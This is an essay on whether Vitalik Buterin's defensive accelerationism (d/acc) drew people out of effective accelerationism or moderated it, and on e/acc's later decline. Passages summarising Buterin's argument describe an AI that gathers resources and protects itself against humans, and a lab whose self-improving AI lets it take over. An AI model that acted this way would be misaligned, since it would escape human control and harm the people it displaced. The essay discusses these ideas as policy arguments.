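# Did defensive accelerationism and similar labels draw people from effective accelerationism, or moderate it?

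## Effective accelerationism, defensive accelerationism and their supporters

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), is a pro-technology movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its supporters want technology, above all artificial intelligence, to develop as fast as possible, and they oppose most restrictions on it. During 2023 it spread from a few pseudonymous accounts to famous investors, who added the label to their names. That November Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed an alternative called d/acc in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). The "d" stands mainly for "defensive". Buterin wanted to speed up technologies that protect people and spread power, and to take more care with the rest. Other labels of the same form followed.

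These offshoots may have drawn people out of e/acc, made e/acc itself milder, or changed little. The outcome depended on what e/acc's supporters already believed, which varied a good deal, and on how much Buterin was asking them to give up.

### Origins and beliefs

The central figure in effective accelerationism is Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who once worked at Google and who posted as "Beff Jezos". He got to know another pseudonymous user, Bayeslord, on Twitter Spaces, the site's live audio rooms. diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023) is a rough transcript of a Space from early that year in which the two recalled this period. Bayeslord remembered rooms of five or ten people at three or four in the morning. Verdon said they bonded by mocking AI safety and effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence to work out how to do the most good. Part of EA had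 come to see AI as a possible cause of human extinction. The name "effective accelerationism" was a joke at EA's expense, and Verdon credited it to a third user, "Zesty".

Bayeslord also gave a more serious motive. He had read a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", which, in his loose paraphrase, recommended worldwide surveillance and a world government as necessary for surviving dangerous inventions. He feared that people with influence over AI policy were drifting towards something similar. Most of what e/acc's founders wrote expresses a dread of centralised control. Buterin shares much of that dread, which is probably one reason his alternative had any chance of appealing to them.

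Verdon announced the movement in a May 2022 tweet that he later conceded was partly a "shitpost", according to Nadia Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. That July, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out its doctrine in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of bullet points that begins with thermodynamics. The physicist Jeremy England has proposed that matter in a flow of energy tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture and dissipate more of that energy. His proposal rests on a result in statistical physics that a process is more likely than its exact reverse by a factor that grows exponentially with the energy it dissipates. Verdon and Bayeslord infer that futures in which matter has become better at capturing free energy and turning it into entropy are more likely. They treat evolution as a special case of that tendency, and intelligence as a version of it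 that works on shorter timescales. They see firms and states as organisms made of many minds, and capitalism as a form of intelligence because it moves resources to whichever of these organisms uses them best.

Verdon and Bayeslord draw their case against regulation from biology. Under Ronald Fisher's theorem on natural selection, a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more among its members. They apply this to companies, cultures and technologies. They argue that top-down rules slow adaptation by reducing variety, and that planners see only part of the system and understand that part through crude models. In the 2023 Space, Verdon accepted that more variance increases the potential for both downside and upside. His example was the pandemic, in which China bet on one national policy while American states tried many and, he argued, reached a good compromise sooner.

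The founders write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". They argue that consciousness will have to move into non-biological forms to spread to the stars, and they expect people to look back on attachment to the human form much as people now look back on geocentrism. They dismiss the worry that our successors might be intelligent but feel nothing, arguing that such "zombies" would lose out to conscious competitors. This argument relies on their earlier assumption that enough intelligence brings consciousness with it. Critics seized on these views. Peter Park, an AI researcher at MIT, told the journalist Kevin Roose that e/acc was a dangerous ideology "inspired by replacing humanity with AI", as Roose reports in *The Automation Race*.

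The argument is weakest where it moves from physics to duty. Even if the universe favours energy-hungry forms of life, it does not follow that anyone ought to help it do so. A reader commenting on the *Notes* made this point with a story about a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the ecosystem.

Many supporters never relied on that step. For *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, Dodds interviewed Rohan Pandey, an AI engineer who had organised an e/acc gathering of about 65 people and who did see his work as an expression of the universe's thermodynamic will. Dodds also interviewed Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist who took the label to mean that progress creates the resources to repair the harm it does, and who worried about job losses from AI. A critic argued in Palladium's *Make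 Yourself Human Again* (2023) that many e/accs did not really take artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at any task) seriously and used it as a political totem. People who used the label could therefore hold quite different beliefs, and a supporter like Davidov had much less to moderate than Verdon did.

### The tag and the people who wore it

Supporters could join e/acc just by adding the label to a display name or profile. Malcolm Collins, a leader of the pronatalist movement, looked for allies in e/acc and told Dodds that he had found no conferences, meetings or foundations. Bayeslord thought the movement's vagueness helped it. He said in the 2023 Space that by posting bare principles instead of long essays, the founders gave critics little to attack, while people who already half-held the beliefs recognised them at once. The Free Press reported that by the end of that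 year, Spaces that had once drawn fewer than ten people were drawing up to 10,000 listeners.

People who used the tag also signalled whom they opposed. E/acc supporters mock their opponents as "doomers", who fear catastrophe from AI, and "decels", who want to slow its development. In *E/acc rising*, Santiago Cortés quotes a Twitter user who called such labels "pronouns for tech people". She noticed that many of the profiles carrying "e/acc" belonged to ordinary users, perhaps hoping to group themselves with the industry's stars. Users can add or remove the tag easily. Because there is no membership list, profiles and public statements are most of the evidence about who joined and who left.

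Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was the most important recruit. In the early-2023 Space he was unsure whether he counted as "a full effective accelerationist". He said that society needed faster growth and more technology, and asked if that was e/acc. Verdon replied "Nailed it", which set a low bar for membership. By September, The Irish Times (2023) reported that the tag was on the profiles of Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator. In November, the day after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, Andreessen posted "E/acc!" (Lichtenberg, 2023). Many accelerationists saw the firing as an attempt by doomers to stop AI.

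The evidence on other prominent backers is thinner. Asparouhova's New Atlantis essay lists three more people who had noticed e/acc: Chris Prucha, co-founder of the software company Notion; Ciaran Lee, co-founder of Intercom; and Jim O'Neill, a science investor and former US official. But she writes only that "some" of the people on her list, which includes Andreessen and Tan, added the tag. Dodds names Martin Shkreli, the drug-company executive convicted of fraud who had moved into medical AI, as a supporter, without mentioning his profile. Roose recounts that Altman once joked to Verdon that "you cannot out-accelerate me", but this is weak evidence that he adopted the label. The musician Grimes played a DJ set at an e/acc party that November, though she said she deeply disagreed with the movement's ideas.

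### Buterin's alternative

Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) on 16 October and named Beff Jezos and Bayeslord among its "patron saints". 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* reported that he listed "enemies", by which he meant bad ideas and not bad people, and treated any obstruction of AI as a kind of killing, because AI could prevent deaths. The manifesto prompted Buterin to reply on 27 November with an essay that Fortune (2023) put at 10,000 words. The people he thanked for comments included Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen's firm, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups to warn that AI could cause extinction.

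Buterin agrees with most of what accelerationists say about the past. On a chart, he writes, the rise in life expectancy over the last century dwarfs even the effect of the world wars, and a decade of delay does enormous harm. He thinks American drug regulators block or stall far too much, and he admits he is uneasy about any argument for slowing technology down, including his own. But he rejects the idea that a "techno-capital machine" will move technology in good directions by itself. He argues that air got cleaner and the ozone layer began to recover because people organised to make it happen, and that solar panels became cheap after decades of deliberate funding. He concludes that progress needs a good direction as well as speed, and that maximising profit will not ensure a good one. He is also wary of the e/acc enthusiasm for military technology, which seems to him to assume that America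 will always be on the right side.

Buterin takes from people who fear AI the claim that it differs in kind from earlier inventions because it is a new type of mind that may overtake ours. Nearly any goal would give such a mind reasons to gather resources and protect itself, and humans could stand in the way of both. Buterin calls this speculative, but notes that the argument has survived over a decade of scrutiny, and he cites a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers on average put the chance of AI killing everyone at 5–10%. He also describes two fears that do not depend on extinction. Humans could survive as the pets of kindly machines, or a dictator with automated surveillance and robot soldiers could rule without anybody's cooperation.

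Buterin then rejects the usual remedies from both camps. Many in the AI safety camp wanted a licensing regime or a single international consortium to build advanced AI, but he thinks hardly anyone trusts a single body with that power. He ran nine small online polls asking whether people would prefer one group to have a monopoly on advanced AI or everyone to wait ten years, and a majority chose the delay each time, though his followers are not a random sample. Accelerationists commonly favored having many competing AIs, so that none dominates. Buterin expects the leader to pull away if AIs can improve themselves. He draws on his years of trying to keep Ethereum from depending on any one piece of software, where it took constant, deliberate effort to bring the leading program's share down from above 70% to under 45%.

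He would speed up technology that helps defenders more than attackers. His model is Switzerland, which is hard to invade. He thinks the mountains that protect it are part of the reason it has been free to govern itself loosely. The essay covers four areas.

- Physical resilience: infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains break, such as the Starlink satellite internet that kept Ukraine connected during the war.
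- Protection against disease: cleaner indoor air, germ-killing ultraviolet light, early detection of outbreaks, and vaccines that local factories can make and people can give themselves.
- Computer security: hardened operating systems, blockchains, and zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a fact, such as citizenship, without revealing who they are.
- Defence against falsehood and fraud: prediction markets, and tools like Community Notes, which adds corrections to posts on X when users from opposing political sides approve them.

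Buterin admits that some technologies could fall on either side of the line, and that this list does not deal with superintelligent AI. For that he suggests tools that extend human thinking, then brain–computer interfaces, and eventually perhaps uploading human minds to computers. Like Verdon, he can imagine intelligence moving beyond biology, but he wants today's humans to make that transition themselves and keep control throughout. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, admired the essay but noted that Buterin wants investment to follow something other than profit without specifying what change to markets would bring that about.

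He was open about recruiting. He wrote that the AI safety movement's message to developers seemed to be that they should just stop, while e/acc told them they were already heroes. D/acc would tell them to build, and make money, but to choose more carefully what they built. He described it to e/acc readers as "a subspecies of e/acc", and to effective altruists as a re-branding of their existing idea of differential technology development, which means developing protective technologies before dangerous ones.

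D/acc was one of several variants. Santiago Cortés counted at least seven forks or sub-labels within e/acc by December 2023. In 2024 the company builder Entrepreneur First launched def/acc, a start-up programme for defensive technologies, and its name also became a label.

### What would count as an effect

If the offshoots drew people away, there should be a record of people who called themselves e/acc, then adopted d/acc or another offshoot and dropped the old label. Buterin doesn't count because he wrote as a sympathetic outsider, and neither does someone from the AI safety camp who adopts d/acc. Buterin's "subspecies" line makes the count harder, since a supporter could accept it and use both labels.

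If e/acc moderated, people who kept the name would have come to accept limits or dangers they had earlier rejected. The founders were never quite as reckless as their slogans. Asparouhova quotes Bayeslord insisting in 2023 that e/acc had nothing against alignment research (the effort to make AI do what people intend), which he called "reliability engineering". Speaking well of alignment in 2025 would therefore not be a change. Moderation would be Verdon treating extinction as a serious possibility, backing some government restriction on AI, or caring whether humans remain in charge.

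The offshoots had no effect if e/acc neither lost people nor became more moderate, or if it did so for other reasons. Two other events in late 2023 could have been responsible. OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November, ten days before Buterin's essay appeared, and Forbes revealed Beff Jezos's identity within about a week of the essay. Roose thought the unmasking took away some of e/acc's mystique but not its followers' enthusiasm. Someone who dropped the e/acc tag from their profile that winter could have been reacting to any of these events, or could just have been bored, since Santiago Cortés compared the pace at which the tech world changes ideologies to fast fashion. Crediting an offshoot requires, beyond a matching date, either the person's own statement that d/acc changed their mind or Buterin's arguments in their later writing.

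## The case that defensive accelerationism gave e/acc supporters a way to change position

The claim that d/acc changed minds within e/acc has two versions. In the first, people stopped calling themselves e/acc and adopted the new name. In the second, d/acc was a middle position that let people admit AI carried some danger while still considering themselves pro-technology. For example, a founder could keep the e/acc tag on their profile, praise Buterin's essay, and from then on grant that some worries about AI were reasonable.

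The more promising claim is that defensive accelerationism moderated e/acc supporters' views without drawing them away, because Buterin never asked them to leave. He told them they could accept his argument as accelerationists. If this worked, it would mostly have changed what people were willing to say about AI risk, and counting profile tags would understate the effect.

### Changing position without backing down

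People rarely abandon a view in front of their opponents after defending it loudly. E/acc supporters had spent 2023 mocking the AI safety camp, so a supporter with private doubts could either keep quiet or join the people they had mocked. Buterin's defensive accelerationism gave doubters another position they could take publicly.

A drawing near the start of Buterin's essay shows how little he asked accelerationists to give up. He adapted it from a popular internet image of a boy standing on a road, and he explained his version in a July 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation with roots in effective altruism. In the accelerationist picture, a single road leads to a bright castle and a bear is chasing the boy, so slowing down will kill him. In Buterin's picture the bear is still there, but the road ahead forks, and one branch leads to a dark castle. An accelerationist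 can accept this picture and still believe that standing still is deadly, because the only new idea in it is that the road forks.

The name works in the same way. A supporter who moves from "e/acc" to "d/acc" changes one letter and keeps the suffix that shows they want technology to speed up. Buterin called d/acc a "subspecies" of e/acc, so they have nothing to recant. At the end of *My techno-optimism*, he made similar offers to seven other audiences, including libertarians, public health advocates and solarpunks, who imagine a green high-tech future. He told nearly all of them that d/acc was a version or extension of something they already believed.

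The new name also let its users avoid the labels "doomer" and "decel". "Effective altruist" was equally unwelcome, particularly in the crypto world, because Sam Bankman-Fried, the disgraced founder of the crypto exchange FTX, had helped to fund that movement. The crypto news site Unchained reminded its readers of this in the week Buterin's essay came out, and told them that his "D" did not stand for "deceleration". Buterin's manner also helped. Roberts (2023), in *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now*, pointed out that he showed no contempt for people who disagreed with him, and contrasted this with Andreessen's us-versus-them tone.

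Buterin then described the danger in terms that e/acc supporters already used. Wiblin, the 80,000 Hours interviewer, asked him why even people who were very sceptical of the AI safety case had liked the essay. Buterin thought it was because he took the prospect of a totalitarian world government as seriously as the prospect of AI killing everyone. His example was Russia, where the authorities let a protest go ahead, use cameras and facial recognition to identify the protesters, and knock on their doors at two in the morning days or weeks later. He suggested that people who might tolerate their own government running the world imagine a dice roll that picks a major government at random.

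E/acc's founders feared central control and blamed regulators for it. Buterin argued that an unregulated AI race could produce it too. He doubted that competing AIs would stay balanced, because better AI may also improve faster. Suppose one developer's AI is twice as capable as another's. If both improve by 10% a year, the leader is still twice as capable a decade later. But if the leader starts at 20% a year and the follower at 10%, the lead widens to about 2.2 times after one year and 2.4 times after two, and it keeps growing. Buterin's worst case is a sudden jump, such as a discovery that multiplies someone's computing power by a hundred. The owner could use it to find the remaining improvements before anyone else and then take over. A supporter who accepts this argument comes to fear the AI race because they hate centralised power, without having to adopt any of the AI safety camp's assumptions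 about deceptive machines.

Finally, defensive accelerationism's remedy is to build things. Alignment research also gave worried developers something to do, but Buterin thought it did not pay. He told Wiblin that people "need a vision to be fighting for", since a campaign to delay AI only gains time and leaves open how to use it. He advised people who were e/acc because they believed in the glory of a superintelligent humanity to work on brain–computer interfaces. He also said that "e/acc-ing" tools that help people work with AI would be "super awesome".

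Someone who went along with all of this would now believe that markets do not steer technology well by themselves and that AI differs in kind from earlier inventions. They would also accept some role for the state, since Buterin told libertarians that d/acc allowed for government intervention where cultural pressure failed. Those beliefs contradict much of what Verdon and Bayeslord wrote in 2022. The case for the middle position is that Buterin made this large change of mind feel small.

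### The reception in late 2023

Buterin had asked people from both camps to comment on drafts. Besides Krishnan and Soares, he thanked Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the main funders of AI safety research. The response was probably warmer partly because he had already dealt with some objections.

Buterin's essay won approval from the safety side. The Center for AI Safety, a research group, led the early December 2023 issue of its newsletter, *AISN #27*, with the essay and called it a more nuanced perspective than Andreessen's or e/acc's. The newsletter suggested that scientists and chief executives might find the goal of building technology more inspiring than the goal of slowing it down. That is close to Buterin's account of why d/acc might win people over, and it came from an organisation that e/acc supporters would have called "doomer".

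Nielsen, a scientist and writer on technology, published his notes two days after Buterin's essay. He most liked that it was "not a totalizing vision". He disliked totalizing ideologies, meaning simple models of principle that "tend to work horribly in practice", and his examples ranged from Marxism-Leninism to "e/acc's techno-capitalism". He thought Buterin had instead held several true but conflicting ideas at once, which made the message less simple than e/acc's or the doomers'. The notes are good evidence that a thoughtful reader saw d/acc as an alternative to both, but they are little evidence about e/acc's members, since Nielsen was not one.

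Writers on crypto also placed Buterin between the camps, though not always midway. Roberts reported that Buterin endorsed much of Andreessen's manifesto but wanted more caution on AI. Unchained's writer thought that both effective altruism and e/acc led to authoritarianism, and welcomed Buterin's rejection of rule by a small group from either side. But the same writer judged him "more clearly allied" with e/acc, and saw d/acc largely as a new name for the left-wing libertarianism that Ethereum's community already held. If so, many of the people most likely to adopt the label in late 2023 would have been Ethereum developers who had never supported e/acc.

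Evidence from inside e/acc is much thinner. The most important item is a repost by Andreessen. Wiblin said in the 2024 interview that he believed the essay might be the only thing ever "positively retweeted" by both Andreessen and AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, an account that posts warnings about AI wiping out humanity. His wider impression was that everyone had received the essay well, including people who identified with e/acc. He was recalling events from more than six months earlier, and he hedged the remark about the reposts. He also puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 10%, so he had reason to welcome signs of agreement. Still, he followed the quarrel closely and had no obvious motive to invent the repost.

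The e/acc founders seem not to have published a direct reply to Buterin in those first weeks. Forbes had just revealed Verdon's identity, and he was busy with that. *E/acc and the political compass of AI war*, a pseudonymous post on the forum The Motte, reproduces the statement he made afterwards. In that statement, Verdon said he had started the Beff Jezos account to spread "hope, optimism, and a will to build the future". Buterin could have said the same. But Verdon also said that thermodynamic physics and AI held many of the answers civilisation needed, which was e/acc's original doctrine, and he promoted Extropic, his AI hardware start-up.

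On 8 December, eleven days after Buterin's essay, Verdon and Bayeslord appeared together on the Upstream podcast episode *E36* (2023). The producers advertised Verdon's account of his unmasking and a discussion of "why crypto will save AI", and did not mention Buterin or d/acc. Buterin's name may well have come up in the conversation, but the silence elsewhere suggests that the founders did not think they had to answer the essay. They did not denounce it either, which helped supporters who were tempted by d/acc, because nobody in authority had declared it incompatible with e/acc.

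### Whether approval meant agreement

Andreessen's repost is weak evidence that he changed his view, and his statements before and after it point the other way. His manifesto, published six weeks before Buterin's essay, described a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" against technology. 404 Media quoted his list of the campaign's names, which begins with "existential risk" and includes "tech ethics" and "risk management". Buterin's essay has a section headed "Existential risk is a big deal". If Andreessen agreed with that section, he had reversed himself on an idea he had just called an attack on life, and there is no sign that he ever announced such a reversal.

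Andreessen was making similar arguments nearly two years later. *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen* (Andreessen and Ellis, 2025) discusses e/acc's roots in thermodynamics and compares present worries about AI to earlier debates over nuclear technology. According to his firm's summary, he also explained why AI "is best understood as code". Buterin's case for special caution starts from the opposite premise, that AI is a new type of mind. Someone who rejects that premise can still enjoy the rest of the essay, including the life-expectancy chart, the attack on slow drug regulators and the distrust of world government. Andreessen probably reposted it for those parts.

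The praise from other readers has a similar problem, because they understood the essay differently. The Center for AI Safety told its subscribers that Buterin regards AI specifically as an existential threat to humanity. Unchained's writer was pleased that he gave "short shrift to the sci-fi fantasies of destructive AI". The Center for AI Safety's summary is the accurate one, since Buterin discussed extinction at length before turning to the fear of humans ending up as pets. Unchained's writer was friendly and had evidently read the essay with some care, but he still believed that Buterin shared his impatience with doomers. E/acc supporters could have made the same mistake, and anyone who did would have liked the essay without conceding anything.

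Wiblin told Buterin that a cynic might think everyone liked the essay because it did not choose a side. Enthusiasts could read in it that technology is usually good, and worriers that AI might be an exception, but it left open which of those points should decide policy. Elsewhere in the interview, Wiblin said that someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at one in a thousand should want to go faster, because AI's benefits, including its power to reduce other risks, would outweigh the danger, while someone who puts it at one in two should want drastic change. Both can truthfully say that AI carries some risk. So if e/acc supporters did start saying this after November 2023, their views may have changed a lot or hardly at all, depending on how likely they thought catastrophe was, which Buterin did not ask readers to estimate in the essay.

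Buterin replied that policy has more than one dimension. He thought he could do more good by influencing what people choose to build than by arguing for faster or slower development, because he believed the ambitious people who build AI are far from pure profit-maximisers and respond to ideas about what is worth doing. This is a reasonable defence of the essay, and probably the best available. But much of the cynic's objection remains, since a person can take the advice, start a company making germ-killing lamps, and oppose every restriction on AI as firmly as before.

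The essay contains proposals that its accelerationist admirers would have found hard to accept. Buterin asked whether people might prefer an outright ban on extremely advanced AI research to the licensing schemes then under discussion. The ban might exempt biomedical AI, and developers would have to open-source the models that remained legal. An e/acc supporter who endorsed that would clearly have moderated. Andreessen's repost does not show whether he had noticed the passage.

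### Too vague, or just vague enough

Critics who liked Buterin's aims worried that the idea was too vague to guide anyone. Nielsen doubted that people could sort technologies into offensive and defensive. Countries with nuclear weapons have often described them as defensive, and most technologies have both uses. This matters for the face-saving argument because an e/acc supporter who can class nearly any project as defensive can adopt the new label without dropping any.

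Nielsen also doubted that the message to builders was "compelling enough". Safety and security are public goods, which people benefit from whether or not they pay, so markets supply too little of them. His example was Covid vaccines, whose makers captured almost none of the value they created. He thought the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times the profit. Buterin invited developers to build profitable defensive things, but if Nielsen is right, the most useful ones often pay badly while AI pays well, and a new label alone would not persuade developers to choose them.

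The day after his first notes, Nielsen added a larger reservation. Some dangerous technologies, which he called "recipes for ruin", might be easy to make once somebody discovers how, and impossible to defend against. If they exist, he argued, building defences is a good start but does not solve the central problem of how to avoid discovering them. He wanted d/acc to have an answer to that before he would embrace it. Buterin admitted to Wiblin that his list of defensive technologies makes most sense if superintelligence is fifty years away and looks nearly pointless if it is five. He could not rule out either date, so he thought it was worth doing some work for each.

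Others disliked the label itself. Nielsen said that visions of the future need a good name to survive and that well-named ones tend to attract tribes, which he called "often the enemy of good thought". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where much of the AI safety camp argues, was also wary of founding another ideology. A tribe could make d/acc less useful as a way out of e/acc. A label offers cover only if it is common enough to need no explanation, but once it has a loyal following, adopting it starts to look like changing sides. By March 2026 the description of *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), a podcast debate, presented e/acc and d/acc as "two competing views". A supporter who read that would not have seen d/acc as a more selective kind of e/acc.

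A plausible reply to the charge of vagueness is that a position has to be loose to let people out of a public quarrel, because with an exact one they would have to say who had been right. Wiblin made a related point when he told Buterin that he feared both rogue AI and AI-enabled tyranny, but ranked rogue AI higher. He suggested that if many people on both sides feared both and differed only over the order, learning this might make them fight less. On this view, the essay succeeded once an accelerationist could say openly that AI might go badly wrong, and the details could wait. But the reply only helps the case if some of the e/acc supporters who took that easy step later took a harder one, such as backing a particular limit on AI.

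The Motte post is one of the few contemporary descriptions of people changing position, but it describes them leaving the side opposed to e/acc, not e/acc itself. Its author, who disliked what he called the doomers, thought d/acc "the closest to acceptable compromise" he had seen. He said it did not have many adherents yet but was already pulling anxious transhumanists, people who want technology to enhance human beings, out of the doomer coalition. A commenter expected d/acc to last because it gives ambitious young developers a plausible excuse to work on AI, which the commenter considered the most valuable thing they can do.

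## The case that the offshoots made little difference

By 2026 several people who had followed e/acc thought it was dead or close to it, and few of them attributed this even partly to defensive accelerationism (d/acc). Some thought the movement lost its purpose once Washington gave it what it wanted. Others thought that believing in AI had stopped being unusual, that e/acc had never had many members to lose, or that the public had turned against fast AI development. Under any of these explanations, d/acc could still have won followers from outside e/acc.

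The timing of any change helps distinguish these explanations from the d/acc one. If d/acc or def/acc drew people out of e/acc or led them to soften their views, the change should have begun in the months after Buterin's November 2023 essay or after Entrepreneur First launched def/acc in 2024. A slower effect is possible, because people can take a year or more to give up a label. But the later the change came, the more other events could have caused it.

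### Victory in Washington

E/acc may have faded because it succeeded. In a 2026 LessWrong discussion, one commenter wondered whether it had ever been more than a demand for an unregulated technology sector, and thought such a movement would naturally fade once it won. The commenter saw something in Verdon's mixture of machine learning, thermodynamics and economics, but thought most of his followers didn't understand it. The commenter compared e/acc to Dada and Futurism, which shocked people at first. As the world moved their way, people got busy with the details of the new order and forgot the movements' early advocates.

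The demand was urgent in 2023, when President Biden signed an executive order that October requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government. The economist Krugman argues in *Why Big Tech Turned Against Democrats — and Democracy* that Biden's officials were trying to oversee technology like any other industry. He writes that this outraged tech leaders who saw themselves as leading everyone to a glorious future, and that many backed Donald Trump. Krugman dislikes these people, but his account of their motive is close to the one e/acc's founders gave for themselves.

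Tech leaders got most of what they wanted quickly. They had prominent places at Trump's inauguration in January 2025 (Marketplace, *Why Big Tech leaders aligned themselves with White House politics this year*, 2025), and he revoked Biden's AI order the same day. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Embraces Trump* cites a White House action that July to speed up permits for data centres and an order in December against state AI laws. It also criticises Trump for appointing nine tech billionaires to his council of science advisers, alongside one scientist. By the end of the year, Kang's *From A.I. to Chips, Big Tech Is Getting What It Wants* (New York Times, 2025) reported that the president had backed policies that let the industry grow unfettered.

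Sriram Krishnan, whom Buterin had thanked for comments on his d/acc essay, joined the White House in early 2025 as an adviser on AI. He was a good candidate to bring d/acc into federal policy, but the administration's main priorities were data centres, competition with China and fewer rules for AI companies. By autumn 2026 it had even taken up e/acc's original quarrel with effective altruism. The New Republic traces a feud between effective altruists and the White House to a Department of Defense post that read "Americanism, not Effective Altruism".

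E/acc's wealthy backers also stopped needing a slogan. In 2024 opponents of AI regulation had set up a lobbying group called Alliance for the Future. Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025, worked on a far larger scale. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums. According to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), the organisers copied the strategy of the crypto industry's super PAC, which was to raise a very large fund, spend part of it against candidates who wanted unwelcome rules, and spread the rest among friends in both parties. They said they had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife together gave $25 million.

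The group's biggest target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had backed AI regulation in his state. Its affiliate Think Big spent over $8 million to keep him out of Congress, and he lost his primary (Scripps News, *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, 2026). The group's website describes its aim as a "positive, forward-looking agenda for AI innovation". A candidate could accept its money without having any view on effective accelerationism's ideas about thermodynamics, and Andreessen could pursue the same policies whether or not he kept the label on his profile.

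Leading the Future's stated support for regulation is weak evidence that d/acc moderated accelerationists. Its strategist Zac Moffatt called for "a national regulatory framework on AI" in Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*, which is milder than calling obstruction of AI a form of killing. But its candidates oppose a patchwork of state laws, and a single national law could replace the strict rules that some states had already passed. Companies have long wanted one lenient regulator instead of fifty, and that position did not depend on Buterin's essay. His essay also does not address whether Congress or the states should write the rules, the main issue the super PACs were fighting over. The main opposing network, Public First, had Anthropic's backing and wanted stricter oversight. The largest sums therefore went to accelerationists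 and to people close to the AI safety camp, and d/acc had no network of comparable size.

The victory had consequences that might have embarrassed anyone still using the label. In 2025, 404 Media published *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*, in which Emanuel Maiberg blamed Trump for tariffs that hurt tech companies and for a brain drain. Marketplace also reported a new $100,000 fee on petitions for H-1B visas, which the tech industry uses to hire skilled foreigners. Maiberg counted Elon Musk as an effective accelerationist, although Musk had signed an open letter in March 2023 asking for a pause in training the largest AI models. By 2025, journalists could evidently use "e/acc" for almost any tech billionaire who supported Trump.

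These accounts explain why e/acc's backers ought to have been disillusioned, but none includes a backer saying so. The LessWrong commenter thought some people in e/acc were really disillusioned while others believed everything was going well, but named nobody. Andreessen and Horowitz, the two biggest donors with e/acc connections, showed little sign of regret. They gave $116 million in the 2026 election cycle, mainly to Republicans, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

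If e/acc faded because it had won, the tag should have stayed popular through the 2024 campaign and declined from early 2025, more than a year after Buterin's essay. The fullest recollection of the decline puts the peak in the summer of 2024, which roughly fits. That is a little early for the victory explanation, but it is a worse fit for the idea that d/acc drew away the movement's followers in d/acc's first months. Victory does not easily explain moderation, because people who have just won have little reason to concede that their opponents had a point. If e/acc's leaders did become milder, something else caused it.

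### Belief in AI stopped being unusual

A 2026 LessWrong essay by someone who had watched the movement online recalls that e/acc peaked in summer 2024. The essayist remembered seeing the tag on the profiles of founders building small software businesses, famous venture capitalists, and far-right posters who enjoyed the attention and Twitter's payments to creators. In the essayist's view, they were united by rebellion against the government and against people who had doubted them. By 2026, the essayist found hardly any mention of e/acc on Twitter or on popular technology podcasts.

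The essayist's explanation is that a movement can weaken just as its subject becomes more important. In 2024, a person who believed that AI would change everything stood out from friends who thought it was a toy. Once nearly everyone agreed that AI mattered, that belief no longer set anyone apart. The essayist compares AI accelerationists to hackers in the early days of the internet. Knowing your way around networks made you special then, but the internet became an ordinary commercial tool, and "hacker" came to suggest a criminal or a man alone in a dark room. In this account, AI accelerationism weakened because its technology became part of ordinary office software, not because its supporters were defeated or absorbed into a larger group.

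The essayist adds that AI's effects were disappointing even though its abilities were not. Startups released many mediocre products, and founders who were early to write software with AI found that competitors could easily copy their work. Students who had raved about each new model now dreaded the job market. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek offered comparable models at a fraction of the price, which took away some of the national pride Americans had felt. These conditions made a politics of unlimited optimism hard to sustain.

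This account fits the purpose of the tag, which could not show which side people were on if everyone used it. Some outside evidence also supports it. In a December 2025 survey for Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 48% of American voters said they used AI at least monthly, six points more than in June. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, complained that people now treat it as settled fact that AI is the most transformative technology ever and that everyone can only adapt to it. She thinks such beliefs resemble a cult's, so she has no reason to flatter accelerationists by exaggerating how widely the beliefs are held.

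The LessWrong essayist thinks AI came to seem ordinary, while Maréchal describes a public that expects it to transform everything. Events in 2026 were closer to her description. By September, senators from both parties were talking about AI as a danger to the human race. If the essayist were right, wanting AI to go faster should then have become distinctive again, and e/acc should have revived as a rebellion against the new consensus, but it has not obviously done so.

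Normalisation is gradual, so the explanation does not depend on an exact date. It does imply that e/acc kept growing for more than half a year after Buterin's essay, through the period when praise for d/acc was warmest. A defender of d/acc could reply that newcomers may have hidden the departure of earlier supporters, and that def/acc only started in 2024. The evidence can't settle this, because the essay proposing normalisation relies on one person's memory, without a count of profiles or interviews with people who had removed the tag. That essay does not consider d/acc as a cause, even to reject it, which would be odd if the decline had consisted largely of people switching from e/acc to d/acc in their profiles.

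### A small movement with a large reputation

Effective accelerationism may never have had many adherents to lose. Another 2026 LessWrong post, *What is up with e/acc*, began with a conversation about whom a documentary maker should interview to represent the accelerationist side. *The AI Doc*, a documentary the post's author had recently watched, gave Beff Jezos perhaps the most screen time of its optimists, but the author wondered whether many e/accs existed. The author considered few of them notable and had met about three, each with highly unorthodox views.

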